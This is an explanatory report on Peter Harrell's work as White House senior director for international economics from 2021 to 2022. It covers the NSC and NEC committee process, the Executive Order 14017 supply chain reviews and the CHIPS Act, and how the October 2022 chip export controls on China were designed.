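# Peter Harrell and economic security policy at the Biden National Security Council, 2021–22

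## What was Peter Harrell's job at the White House?

Peter Harrell is an American lawyer who served at the White House from January 2021 through 2022 as senior director for international economics. He held a joint appointment to the National Security Council (NSC), whose staff coordinates foreign and security policy across government departments, and the National Economic Council (NEC), whose staff does the same for economic policy. His field, economic security, covers areas where trade, investment and technology policy overlap with defence and diplomacy. In those two years the Biden administration reviewed the country's dependence on foreign supply chains and imposed sanctions and export controls on Russia. (Export controls forbid selling or transferring listed items abroad, or require a government licence to do so.) In October 2022 it also restricted China's access to advanced chips and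 chipmaking tools. Harrell is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

### The two councils

Congress created the NSC in 1947 to advise the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. By law, its members are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), "NSC" can also mean the council's staff or the meetings in which the White House resolves differences between agencies. Harrell belonged to the staff, which answers to the national security adviser, then Jake Sullivan. Congress has capped the policy staff at 200 people. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* explains that senior staff tend to be political appointees, while most junior staff are career officials on loan from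 a department.

The NEC is younger and has a weaker legal basis. President Clinton created it by executive order in January 1993, and George W. Bush's transition team nearly abolished it eight years later. *Establishment of the National Economic Council* (The White House, 1993), Clinton's order, required every executive department to coordinate economic policy through the new council but kept the treasury secretary as the government's senior economic official. Robert Rubin, the first director, recalled that the aim was to "fix a process problem", because many agencies had a stake in economic policy and needed a shared forum. According to *The National Economic Council* (Bledsoe and Mayer, 2024), a guide for incoming White House staff, most former directors see the council's main role as an "honest broker" among those agencies. The guide also cites the scholar Chris Dolan, who argued that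 Rubin and his early successors used the council to maximise their own power.

### What a senior director can decide

Each senior director runs one office, or directorate, of the NSC staff. In February 2021 an NSC spokesperson said that virtually every directorate would work on China, and Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021) published her list of who led each one. Harrell led international economics, and Tarun Chhabra led a separate office for technology and national security.

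A senior director exerts influence mainly by chairing meetings. Biden's system had three tiers of committees below the president. The lowest tier consisted of interagency policy committees, where officials of assistant secretary rank managed a region or topic day to day and a member of the NSC staff presided. Next came the Deputies Committee, for the second-in-command of each department, and then the Principals Committee, for the department heads. Kelly Adams-Smith, who managed the committee process as the NSC's deputy executive secretary from 2011 to 2013, wrote in 2026 that officials traditionally try to decide at the lowest level possible and send up only what they cannot settle. When that works, officials settle many questions in meetings that a senior director chairs.

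A senior director lacks legal power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and a control takes effect when BIS issues a rule. The Treasury runs most financial sanctions. A senior director can call the meeting, frame the options and press the departments towards a common position, but he cannot sign the rule, and a department that objects can take its case to a more senior level.

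In practice, NSC staff who are supposed to coordinate policy can end up helping to run it. Matthew Goodman, who worked on the NSC staff under George W. Bush and Obama, wrote in CSIS's *Economics Belongs in the NSC* that he tried to act as an honest broker but "often found myself getting uncomfortably involved in day-to-day policy work" at the Treasury, the State Department and elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service also records complaints that relatively junior NSC staff micromanage the departments. An active holder of the post could therefore probably do more than its formal description suggests.

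### Why one official answered to both councils

Economic questions with a security side tend to be claimed by both the NSC and NEC staffs or by neither. Clinton dealt with this by merging the two councils' international economics staffs into one joint office. Bush enlarged the joint staff and also made the NEC's deputy for international economics a deputy national security adviser. Bledsoe and Mayer quote the reasoning of the time, that a shared desk would "make sure the economic people don't run off with foreign policy and vice versa." In practice, they add, Bush's deputy worked largely within the NSC's orbit.

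The Trump administration kept a joint arrangement until 2019, when Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, closed the NSC's international economics office and handed its work to the NEC. The move was part of a plan to shrink the NSC staff, which had grown from 12 policy officials in 1962 to more than 200. Goodman agreed that the staff was too large but thought this cut was a mistake. He cited the administration's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which it had blacklisted before easing some of the restrictions. He attributed some of the wavering to Trump's use of the company as a bargaining chip, but he thought the bigger problem was that the White House had not weighed the security case against the commercial case and the effect on rural broadband at the outset. He wanted the senior international economics official to report to both councils again, though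 he conceded that personalities and process matter as much as the organisation chart.

The joint arrangement returned under Biden, and Harrell's appointment was part of it. His full title was special assistant to the president and senior director for international economics and competitiveness, according to *Peter Harrell*, a biography on the US Export-Import Bank's website. He ranked below the deputy national security adviser for international economics. Daleep Singh held that post in two separate periods, according to Statecraft, an interview series on policymaking. Part of Harrell's work was explaining policy to business. USCIB, a trade association of internationally active companies, hosted him while he was in office. It described him as "dual-hatted" and reported that he set out the administration's priorities on trade and other matters and took questions.

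### His background and portfolio

Harrell came to the job with a background in sanctions. He joined the State Department in 2009 and spent three years on its Policy Planning Staff, where he helped develop Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's agenda for "economic statecraft", the use of economic tools in foreign policy. From 2012 to 2014 he was the deputy assistant secretary responsible for sanctions and for countering the financing of terrorism and other threats. In that role he was closely involved in the sanctions on Iran, Syria and Russia and the easing of those on Myanmar, according to FPRI's *Peter Harrell*, an earlier think-tank biography. From 2015 until early 2021 he practised law privately, advising companies on sanctions compliance and geopolitical risk, and wrote on policy as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He joined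 Biden's transition team in September 2020.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where Harrell was later a nonresident scholar, gives the fullest list of his White House work in *Peter Harrell*. The first item is the supply chain programme under Executive Order 14017, which he co-led.

He also worked on global strategies for digital policy, telecommunications and 5G. Goodman had based his case for a joint office on these subjects. He worried that China's "Digital Silk Road", its programme of building digital infrastructure abroad, would spread Chinese-preferred telecommunications standards and Beijing's political influence.

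Harrell "spearheaded" the American side of negotiations with the European Union on the Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies move personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU's highest court had struck down the framework's predecessor in 2020 over American surveillance law. The talks therefore involved both commerce and intelligence agencies, and an official with a place in both councils was clearly useful.

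The biographies also call him the White House representative to CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The treasury secretary chairs the committee, and its nine standing members are seven departments, the trade representative's office and the White House science office. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* lists the NSC and NEC only among the offices that "observe and, as appropriate, participate". After the parties file a full notice, the committee has 45 days to review a deal and can take another 45 to investigate. It may clear the deal, attach conditions to reduce the risk, or refer the case to the president, who then has 15 days to announce a decision. A White House representative hears the arguments throughout, can speak for the president's staff, and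 is well placed to know early which cases might reach the president.

According to Carnegie's biography, Harrell also "worked on" the sanctions and export controls that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to *Peter Harrell*, a later biography from the technology policy think tank ITIF, he "led policy processes" to impose them. The description of his supply chain work changes similarly, from "co-led" in the Carnegie biography to "led" in ITIF's. The stronger wording may well be accurate, since a senior director leads a policy process when he chairs an interagency committee. But it only describes running the meetings, and doesn't establish whose view prevailed in them.

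None of these biographies mentions the October 2022 controls on chips for China. Neither does USCC's *Peter Harrell*, which accompanied his May 2024 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. An introduction on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, comes closest, listing "export controls" among the subjects of his White House work without naming a country.

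### Between the agencies and the president

That introduction opened a conversation, held before the November 2024 election, in which Harrell described how decisions move through the government. The other guest was Nazak Nikakhtar, a long-serving civil servant who had led BIS in the Trump administration. She said that career officials usually start by working out with their counterparts in other agencies what to do about a problem. If the economic or diplomatic stakes are high enough, they seek agreement at a more senior level, anywhere from assistant secretary to cabinet, and the NSC coordinates that process. Orders sometimes come down from the president, but in her experience issues more often move up from career officials.

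Harrell said the president sets the strategic direction and its scope, such as whether to reduce dependence on China across many sectors or a select few, and whether a ban on American investment there should be sweeping or targeted. Agencies then use their tools to pursue those goals. A few individual cases still go to the president. Harrell would want presidential approval before the government sanctioned one of China's largest companies or put it on the entity list, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell specified goods without a licence. CFIUS cases can also go to the president, because the committee can persuade the parties to drop a deal but only the president has the legal power to block it. Harrell advised presidents and their senior staff to leave decisions about sanctioning mid-level executives and bureaucrats to others.

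Nikakhtar thought this far too kind to recent presidents. She said administrations of both parties announce goals such as deterrence or technological superiority "but stop there", and the agencies have to guess what those goals require. In 20 years, she had not seen them receive specific enough guidance. She thought a president who wants technological superiority should say which legal powers to use, whether export controls, limits on outbound data or limits on capital flows, and how aggressively to use them. She said the vagueness did extra harm because career officials had spent two decades learning that their job was to promote exports, and they moved cautiously without clear instructions to the contrary.

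When the host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that Harrell must disagree, he answered, "I'm not sure I disagree." Harrell said a president should give direction "one or two levels below" the overarching priorities. On foreign investment, for example, the president should say whether screening should focus on technology, also cover supply chains, or remake the whole investment relationship. But he did not think the president should be given a list of 600 Chinese companies to judge one by one. Nikakhtar agreed and added that the White House need not settle the details of chip performance either. They still differed partly in how they judged the record, as she thought this middle level of direction was almost wholly absent and he did not go that far.

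Schneider raised a harder problem, that guidance may be vague because cabinet members disagree about what it should be. Nikakhtar's solution was to appoint people who share the president's objective. Harrell was less concerned about disagreement. He wanted the president to hear the competing views and then choose, and everyone to follow that decision. He cared more about getting departments to combine their tools, and gave an example involving ports. The Coast Guard had made it harder for American ports to buy Chinese cargo cranes, which can collect data on incoming freight, while the administration found infrastructure money to encourage a Japanese manufacturer to build cranes in the United States. Someone had to coordinate the restriction and the funding because they came from different departments.

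An office like the one Harrell had held coordinates the agencies and their tools. Nikakhtar ended by saying that the government needed a small White House team "with qualifications similar to Peter's" to list all the available tools and direct the agencies to use them. As a senior director, Harrell had no authority to give such orders.

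## What did the supply chain reviews do, and what came of them?

On February 24, 2021, five weeks after taking office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14017, which told federal departments to look for weak points in the country's supply chains and propose fixes. Hospitals had run short of masks and gloves the year before, and carmakers were now taking workers off production lines because they lacked computer chips. Harrell co-led the work from the White House, and it is the best documented part of his two years there.

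### How the order worked

*America's Supply Chains* (Federal Register, 2021), the text of the order, gave four departments 100 days to report on one product each. Those four departments and three others had a year to report on six broad sectors.

| Department | 100-day report | One-year report |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Semiconductors and advanced packaging | Information and communications technology (with Homeland Security) |
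| Energy | Large batteries | Energy |
| Defense | Critical minerals | Defence industry |
| Health and Human Services | Pharmaceuticals and their active ingredients | Public health and biological preparedness |
| Transportation | None | Transportation |
| Agriculture | None | Farm commodities and food |

Every report had to list the goods that a supply chain depended on and the events that might interrupt it, from cyberattacks to climate shocks. It also had to identify stages with only one or two suppliers, goods whose supply an unfriendly or unstable country dominated, and possible substitutes. It then had to rank the goods by importance and recommend what to do. The reports went to Biden through Sullivan and Brian Deese, the NEC director. Sullivan and Deese also had to write a covering memorandum for the first set and could add their own recommendations. The order provided no new money,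 so Congress would have to fund anything expensive.

### Harrell's share of the work

Biden had put the heads of both councils in charge of the programme, so Harrell, who was on both staffs, was an obvious choice to work on it. He presented it to reporters twice, each time with Sameera Fazili, the NEC's deputy director. On the day of the signing, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), he promised action as well as studies: "We are not simply planning to order up reports." He expected the remedies to differ by product, since the supply chain for chips looks quite different from the one for rare earths. He named production incentives, spare capacity for emergencies, stockpiles and cooperation with allies as possible remedies.

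Harrell returned on June 8 to present the results, which ran to 250 pages. At that second White House *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), he said Sullivan and Deese had gathered cabinet members that morning to commit to the recommendations. Fazili covered most of the domestic measures and Harrell the international ones. The international measures included more American development finance for suppliers in allied countries and a "trade strike force", led by the US Trade Representative, to act against unfair foreign practices. Harrell explains and defends the programme in the transcripts, but they don't show which recommendations, if any, began with him. The departments were responsible for the underlying reports.

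### The chip review and the CHIPS Act

The Commerce Department's report on semiconductors had the largest consequences. The White House's *100-Day Review Outlines Steps to Strengthen Critical Supply Chains* (2021), a summary of all four reports, put the American share of world chip production at 12%, down from 37% two decades earlier. Taiwan made 92% of leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced processors, and the United States had no capacity to make them. The United States made only 6–9% of the more mature logic chips, which were in short supply.

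The shortage and the dependence on Taiwan were separate problems. In *Experts React* (Reinsch and colleagues), a set of responses from the think tank CSIS, James Lewis blamed the shortage mainly on carmakers. They had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic without allowing for pent-up demand, and chipmakers had switched to supplying phones, computers and games consoles. Better information between buyers and suppliers might prevent another shortage, but only new factories could reduce the dependence on Taiwan. Lewis also pointed out that American firms still led in chip design, manufacturing equipment and overall market share, so the weakness was in fabrication.

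Commerce made seven recommendations, which the White House's *2021–2024 Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* (2024) later restated. The department wanted to help industry through the shortage, support chipmakers' equipment and materials suppliers, and fund research at smaller manufacturers. It also proposed training more workers and changing immigration rules, coordinating with allies, and using export controls and investment screening to protect American technology. The most expensive recommendation was for Congress to fund the CHIPS for America programme of factory subsidies and research, for which the White House requested at least $50 billion.

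Congress had already authorised that programme in its defence bill for fiscal year 2021 but had not funded it, so in the review the administration was backing an existing plan. When a reporter asked in June whether foreign companies could receive the money, Harrell said he expected foreign and American firms to compete for it on the same terms, provided they built in the United States. This partly addressed a concern Goodman raised in the Reinsch collection, that "buy American" preferences would give allies less reason to cooperate.

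The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022. It provided $39 billion in incentives for factories and $11 billion for research, together close to the sum in the review, and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants and chipmaking equipment. It is hard to tell how much the review contributed, because Congress had designed the subsidies before it came out and a national chip shortage was a separate reason to fund them.

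By December 2024, according to the White House, companies had announced $446 billion of investment in American chipmaking since Biden took office. The Commerce Department had proposed more than $36 billion in awards and made final awards of over $10 billion. Most of the $446 billion therefore represents companies' plans. In the same document, the White House acknowledged that the American share of leading-edge capacity was still small and that most of this production would probably stay in Taiwan. It cited an estimate that the foreign plants of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, would contribute less than 10% of the company's output. Eight of the ten largest contractors for packaging and testing chips were based in Taiwan or China.

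### Export controls in the 2021 review

The reviewers recommended export controls on chip technology, but only in general terms. Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper Dive 3* (2021), a law firm's note for exporters, summarised the advice: aim controls at critical chipmaking equipment and technology, and coordinate them with the allied countries that are also key suppliers. The firm found no proposal for a specific rule. It suggested that new controls might fall where the reviewers thought American companies were strongest, in chip design software, etching and deposition machines, and testing equipment.

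The White House had therefore publicly endorsed controls on chipmaking tools 16 months before the October 2022 controls. In 2024 it listed the October 2022 controls as progress on the 2021 recommendation, but officials made that connection afterwards, and the stated reasons differ. The 2021 recommendation aimed to protect the American lead in manufacturing and packaging, while the 2024 review justified the controls chiefly by the danger that China's military would use advanced AI and supercomputers. The 2021 text is good evidence that officials were already thinking about controls on chipmaking tools, but much weaker evidence that the later rules grew out of the supply chain work.

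### The first year's results

On the order's first anniversary, Sullivan and Deese sent Biden the six sector studies and a capstone progress report, the White House's *Executive Order on America's Supply Chains*. In the report, they counted nearly $80 billion in announced American chip investments and more than $100 billion in car industry commitments for batteries and electric vehicles. The Senate and the House had each approved more than $50 billion for chipmaking but had not yet agreed on a single bill.

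Embassy staff monitored important chip plants abroad for signs of pandemic closures, so that American officials could work with the host government to limit the disruption. Sullivan and Deese credited this early alert system with fewer and milder shutdowns, though they gave no figures. The Commerce Department also surveyed the chip market and found that demand in 2021 was as much as 17% above its 2019 level, while factories were running at 90% of capacity or more. A new plant takes two to three years to build, so the government could do little quickly.

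The chip shortage lasted longer than the administration expected. Fazili told reporters in June 2021 that supply bottlenecks were temporary and should clear within a few months. Eight months later, the capstone report described a chip shortage that was still disrupting production, and attributed nearly a third of core inflation in 2021 to car prices that the shortage had pushed up.

The programme did survive as an institution. Biden created a White House Council on Supply Chain Resilience in 2023, and his follow-up order, published in June 2024, reaffirmed the original one (Federal Register, 2024). The council delivered the first four-yearly review in December 2024. The White House announced it in *Biden-Harris Administration Marks Progress Strengthening America's Supply Chains* (2024), which called the country's supply chains "stronger and more resilient" and cited, among other evidence,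 a fall of more than 70% in ocean shipping prices from their peak. Those prices would have fallen somewhat anyway as the pandemic eased, so they are a poor measure of what the reviews achieved.

### Harrell's scorecard

Harrell distinguished more between sectors in his 2024 conversation with Nikakhtar on ChinaTalk. He thought progress had been "quite good" in semiconductors and batteries. Money for batteries had come from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy, and from the Energy Department's loan office.

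Harrell called progress on critical minerals mixed. The White House had warned in 2021 that new American mines alone would still leave manufacturers dependent on China, because it did so much of the world's refining. Harrell put much of the blame on permits, which he said were "incredibly painful" to obtain because many groups oppose new mines. He wanted the president to insist both that mines get built and that they meet environmental standards.

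Pharmaceuticals had made the least progress, which Harrell attributed partly to the administration's initial focus on COVID-19. Limited funding is another likely reason. About 87% of the plants making active ingredients for generic drugs were overseas, and the initial commitment to expanding domestic production was about $60 million. Stephen Morrison of CSIS wrote in 2021 that this was unlikely to accomplish much, because relocating companies' production would cost billions. Harrell's ranking of sectors by progress follows their funding fairly closely, with chips near the top and drugs at the bottom.

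In Harrell's view, whether a report leads to action depends on the people involved. A president can order a policy, but mid-level career officials make the detailed decisions, so whoever writes a report needs to win over the assistant secretaries and undersecretaries who direct those officials. He also wanted the people who wrote a report to stay and carry it out. Harrell himself left a few months after the CHIPS Act passed, before the Commerce Department had awarded the money.

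### Industry's numbers and China's prices

Schneider, the ChinaTalk host, told Harrell that the reports were "fine" but cited mostly industry sources instead of independent government research. He took this as a sign that the government lacked expertise and institutional memory. Harrell responded with his points about official support and continuity, which concern how a report gets carried out, and did not address its sources.

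The best-known number in the chip review gives Schneider some support. When the White House repeated the fall from 37% to 12% in 2024, it cited the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for companies that stood to receive the subsidies. It also said the fall took place over 30 years, from 1990 to 2020, while the 2021 summary had said 20 years. A government about to spend $50 billion had reason to want its own count, though the decline may well be real and companies know their own capacity best. Commerce later began compiling its own figures. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to collect data from companies that accounted for more than 95% of American chip revenue. It published the results in December 2023 and then surveyed how American companies obtain older types of chip.

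Nikakhtar approved of the choice of products but thought the 2021 remedies relied too heavily on subsidies. A company that expects Chinese competitors to undercut it will hesitate to build a factory even with government help, and may not survive if it builds one. She said the June 2021 report should have promised protection from predatory pricing alongside the grants and tax cuts. Jane Nakano, another of Reinsch's colleagues, had warned in 2021 that high American labour costs would undermine the plan for batteries unless the government found a way to fend off cheaper imports.

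Harrell agreed. If the United States paid for mineral processing or older-generation chip plants and China then flooded the market, he said, "our industrial policy will fail." He cited the Reagan administration's response to Japanese competition in the 1980s as a precedent. The administration supported American chipmakers through SEMATECH, a research consortium that the government helped fund, while pressing Japan to open its market and stop selling chips in the United States at unfairly low prices. Harrell concluded that new plants need tariffs or other barriers as well as incentives.

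The 2021 reviewers intended Harrell's trade strike force to address the problem, and he had announced that Commerce would consider investigating imports of neodymium magnets, which motors and many weapons need. The administration later raised tariffs on Chinese goods in selected sectors. But a plan to look for trade cases gives an investor much less assurance than a promise of protection before construction starts, and Harrell did not claim that the review had offered such a promise.

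### The survey he asked for in 2026

On September 16, 2026, Harrell told the House Select Committee on China that the government should act before Chinese products take hold in the American market (*Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy*). In Europe and other open markets, he said, Chinese internet-connected cars had gone from a few percent of new sales to 20–25% within two years. He expected humanoid robots to repeat the history of drones, where China built the whole industry and the United States is now recreating it at great cost. He also discussed evasion, noting, for example, that some exporters illegally relabel Chinese goods as Vietnamese, while others legally ship Chinese parts to a third country for final assembly. He suggested that rules for high-risk products take account of where the parts come from.

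To find such problems early, he recommended a federal survey of import vulnerabilities, modelled on one that Australia completed several years ago. The survey would identify the products for which the United States depends on imports, and then those for which it depends on China in particular.

That request is striking because Harrell had co-led a government-wide review of supply chains five years earlier. The most likely explanation is that the 2021 work did not begin with a search of all American imports for dependence on China. Biden's order named four products at the outset, when shortages and the rivalry with China had already made them obvious candidates. The sector studies covered more, but separate departments wrote them and largely decided for themselves what their sectors included. Commerce has since developed a tool for assessing supply chain risks across the economy, but Harrell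 evidently thinks the search still needs doing. The age of the 2021 work may be part of the reason too, since trade patterns from that year are a poor guide to those of 2026.

A better survey would not have solved every problem. Harrell had singled out neodymium magnets in June 2021, and the Defense Department was already investing in the largest rare earth company outside China, but American manufacturers still depended on Chinese rare earths when China restricted exports in 2025. Harrell told the committee that dependencies built up over 15 to 20 years could not end overnight without shutting down American factories. He cited the department's neodymium programme as the model for building an alternative. The programme now combines grants, loans and equity stakes with commitments to buy the output.

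## How were the October 2022 chip controls made, and what was Harrell's part?

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips and to the machines it would need to make its own advanced chips. The new rules applied to every buyer in the country, whereas earlier controls had mostly targeted named Chinese organisations. Harrell was then in his last months at the White House, and his part in the rules is poorly documented.

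### Controls on named companies

In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university later built world-leading supercomputers with them.

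The Trump administration went further against Huawei, putting it on the entity list in 2019. In 2020 it added a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Foreign factories then needed American permission to make chips for HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, and HiSilicon dropped out of the market for several years. Huawei could still buy many less sensitive goods. Nikakhtar told ChinaTalk that about a year and a half after the listing, officials moved most Huawei applications to case-by-case review, which she said ends in approval more than 99% of the time.

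BIS added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the entity list in December 2020. By default, it would refuse licences only for items needed solely to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means more advanced. SMIC could still hope to buy equipment for older generations. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, objected to the word "blacklist" because BIS may still approve the sale of a less advanced tool to a listed company. He explained this in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), recorded at CNAS, Harrell's former think tank.

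Firm-based controls like these work only if officials know who the real buyer is. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which channels civilian technology to the armed forces, makes that harder. CSIS argued that by October 2022 the administration had given up trying to allow sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies while keeping the chips from the military, and had decided to block sales to both.

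### The Russia controls

The administration had already used country-wide controls that year. When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, BIS began requiring a licence to send Russia almost any listed item in electronics, computing, telecommunications, sensors, navigation, marine technology or aerospace, with a policy of refusing most applications. It also wrote two foreign direct product rules, one for Russia as a whole and a broader one for its military buyers. BIS exempted countries that adopted similar controls, so companies there answered to their own governments, and the United States could offer the exemption in return for cooperation.

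Harrell's work on the Russia export controls is his closest documented link to the chip rules, because officials treated the Russian case as proof that export controls could do more than before. But the two sets of controls had different purposes. CSIS saw the Russia controls as an attempt to push a whole economy into recession and inflation, and the China controls as a narrower attack on particular industries. The Russia controls also had allied backing from the start.

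### The letters and Sullivan's speech

Around September 1, 2022, the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the Commerce Department had informed them by letter that they now needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose such a requirement on a company without publishing a rule, by informing it that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk.

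Investors and commentators saw only this first step, and many thought it would backfire. One estimate cited by CSIS put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China at 95%. Chinese designers could not win customers because their chips were worse, and without customers they could not afford to improve the chips. Barring Nvidia would give them those customers, and it might also push Chinese companies to build an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers relied on. CSIS accepted this reasoning but thought officials had foreseen the problem, since the October rules also restricted the software, factories and machines that a Chinese rival would need.

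Sullivan explained the thinking on September 16 in a speech at a technology summit in Washington, which the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, that was no longer enough, and the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

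A government that aims for a two-generation lead can release something older with each American advance, so the rival's permitted technology keeps improving. If it wants the largest possible lead instead, it has no reason to raise the limit on what the rival can have, and the gap grows as American companies move ahead. Slowing the rival also becomes a legitimate way to widen the gap. CSIS thought the October rules did slow the rival, because they threatened a 14-nanometre production line that SMIC was already running.

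Sullivan also pointed to Russia, which he said had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. He said export controls could be a "strategic asset" that imposed costs on adversaries and, over time, weakened their forces on the battlefield.

In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a former BIS official, called Sullivan's speech "transformational". He said that since the 1990s the United States and its allies had mostly controlled items with an identifiable connection to weapons. In 2018 Congress told the agencies to look for "emerging and foundational" technologies beyond that group, but no official under Trump or Biden had explained what national security meant in this wider sense until Sullivan did.

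The speech probably announced a policy already well advanced. The Nvidia and AMD letters came before it, and the rules that followed three weeks later ran to more than 100 pages. Wolf said nothing leaves BIS until at least the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments have reviewed and cleared it.

### How the rules worked

Wolf described the logic as a chain in which modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines, software and skilled people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule published that October, has a control for each link. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, roughly 1,600 of them for chips and the computers containing them. It would start from a presumption of refusal for most items.

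A chip needed a licence if it could both exchange data with other chips, apart from volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is the number of bits in each operation multiplied by the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second (TOPS). Nvidia's published specifications for its A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, give the following results.

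| Test | Threshold | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer to other chips | 600 gigabytes per second | 600 gigabytes per second |
| Processing at 16 bits | 4,800 | 16 × 312 = 4,992 |
| Processing at 8 bits | 4,800 | 8 × 624 = 4,992 |

The A100 therefore met the first condition exactly and exceeded the second by 4%. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip many of the zeros in the data, but BIS told companies to use the "dense" figures. CSIS gave the processing limit as 300 TOPS, which is correct only at 16 bits; at 8 bits, the limit is 600 TOPS.

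The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the transfer-rate condition to single out chips that can work together by the thousand in data centres. A powerful chip for a games console could still go to China if its connections were slow. But the condition also let Nvidia get around the rule, and it soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. By June 2023 the administration was considering broader restrictions, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), and that October BIS dropped the condition in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). American policy has since loosened. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, wrote that China's restrictions on rare earth exports had frightened the second Trump administration into a less aggressive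 approach.

A separate control covered supercomputers, since a buyer could try to build one from many weaker chips. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion double-precision (64-bit) calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). By Nvidia's peak performance figure, about 5,100 A100s would reach the double-precision threshold. Anyone who knew that a chip or computer was going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the item fell well below the chip threshold.

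The controls on chipmaking depended on what a Chinese factory produced. The limits were:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below.

If a factory made any of these, exporters needed a licence to send it any item under American jurisdiction, including spare parts. If they did not know what a factory made, they still needed a licence for chip-related equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. BIS also restricted exports of certain advanced machines to all Chinese buyers, and of parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking tools. It promised to review licence applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or close partner countries,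 such as Samsung. Estevez said the rules left China free to make chips at 28 nanometres and above, for products like washing machines.

To reach foreign suppliers, BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. Estevez gave the example of a Chinese company that designs an AI chip and plans to have TSMC make it in Taiwan. Because TSMC uses American technology, it would now need a licence to make the chip and send it back to China. BIS also kept firm-based controls within the country-wide policy, widening an existing rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the entity list, including the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek.

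The last control covered people. Existing law already barred "US persons", which includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting foreign nuclear or missile programmes without a licence. BIS now told them that helping an advanced Chinese chip factory could amount to such support, even if they could not tell where the chips would end up. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to service a foreign-made machine in one of these factories. Estevez conceded that this had surprised many people and said BIS was preparing clarifications. He said he wanted to stop people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk." Asked how many Americans had left their jobs, he said he did not know.

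### Acting before allies agreed

BIS gave companies almost no time to prepare. The chipmaking controls took effect on October 7 itself, the limits on US persons on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21. BIS invited comments only after publication, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions. Wolf, whose law firm's clients included many of the affected companies, called the timing "awkward" because companies could not work out the consequences for their supply chains. But he understood why BIS gave no warning, since Chinese buyers would have stockpiled anything it announced in advance. To soften the effect, BIS let many companies continue assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023 if the final customers were outside China.

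Allies had not yet agreed to match the controls. This mattered most for chipmaking machines, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan compete with American toolmakers and could take their sales. On October 27, Estevez said that the United States had acted when it did because national security required it, and that allied governments had known what was coming. They had been asking Washington to show that it had "skin in the game", and he presented the rules as a "down payment". About 11 of the restricted tools came only from American companies. Foreign rivals might eventually develop substitutes, but he expected an agreement before then.

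Estevez's argument had some force, since it is easier to ask an ally to give up sales after giving up one's own. But going first also risked American companies' business, and he would not give a deadline for the deal. Japan and the Netherlands did announce restrictions on their own chipmaking tools in 2023. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), Martijn Rasser, who had interviewed Estevez, and Wolf had already endorsed the decision to go first, concluding that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws.

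The more basic disagreement was over the purpose of the controls. CSIS described a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. Estevez insisted the aim was purely national security. BIS based its case on Chinese military uses of advanced computing, such as designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and on AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive, though he said the overwhelming majority of uses for the controlled items were commercial.

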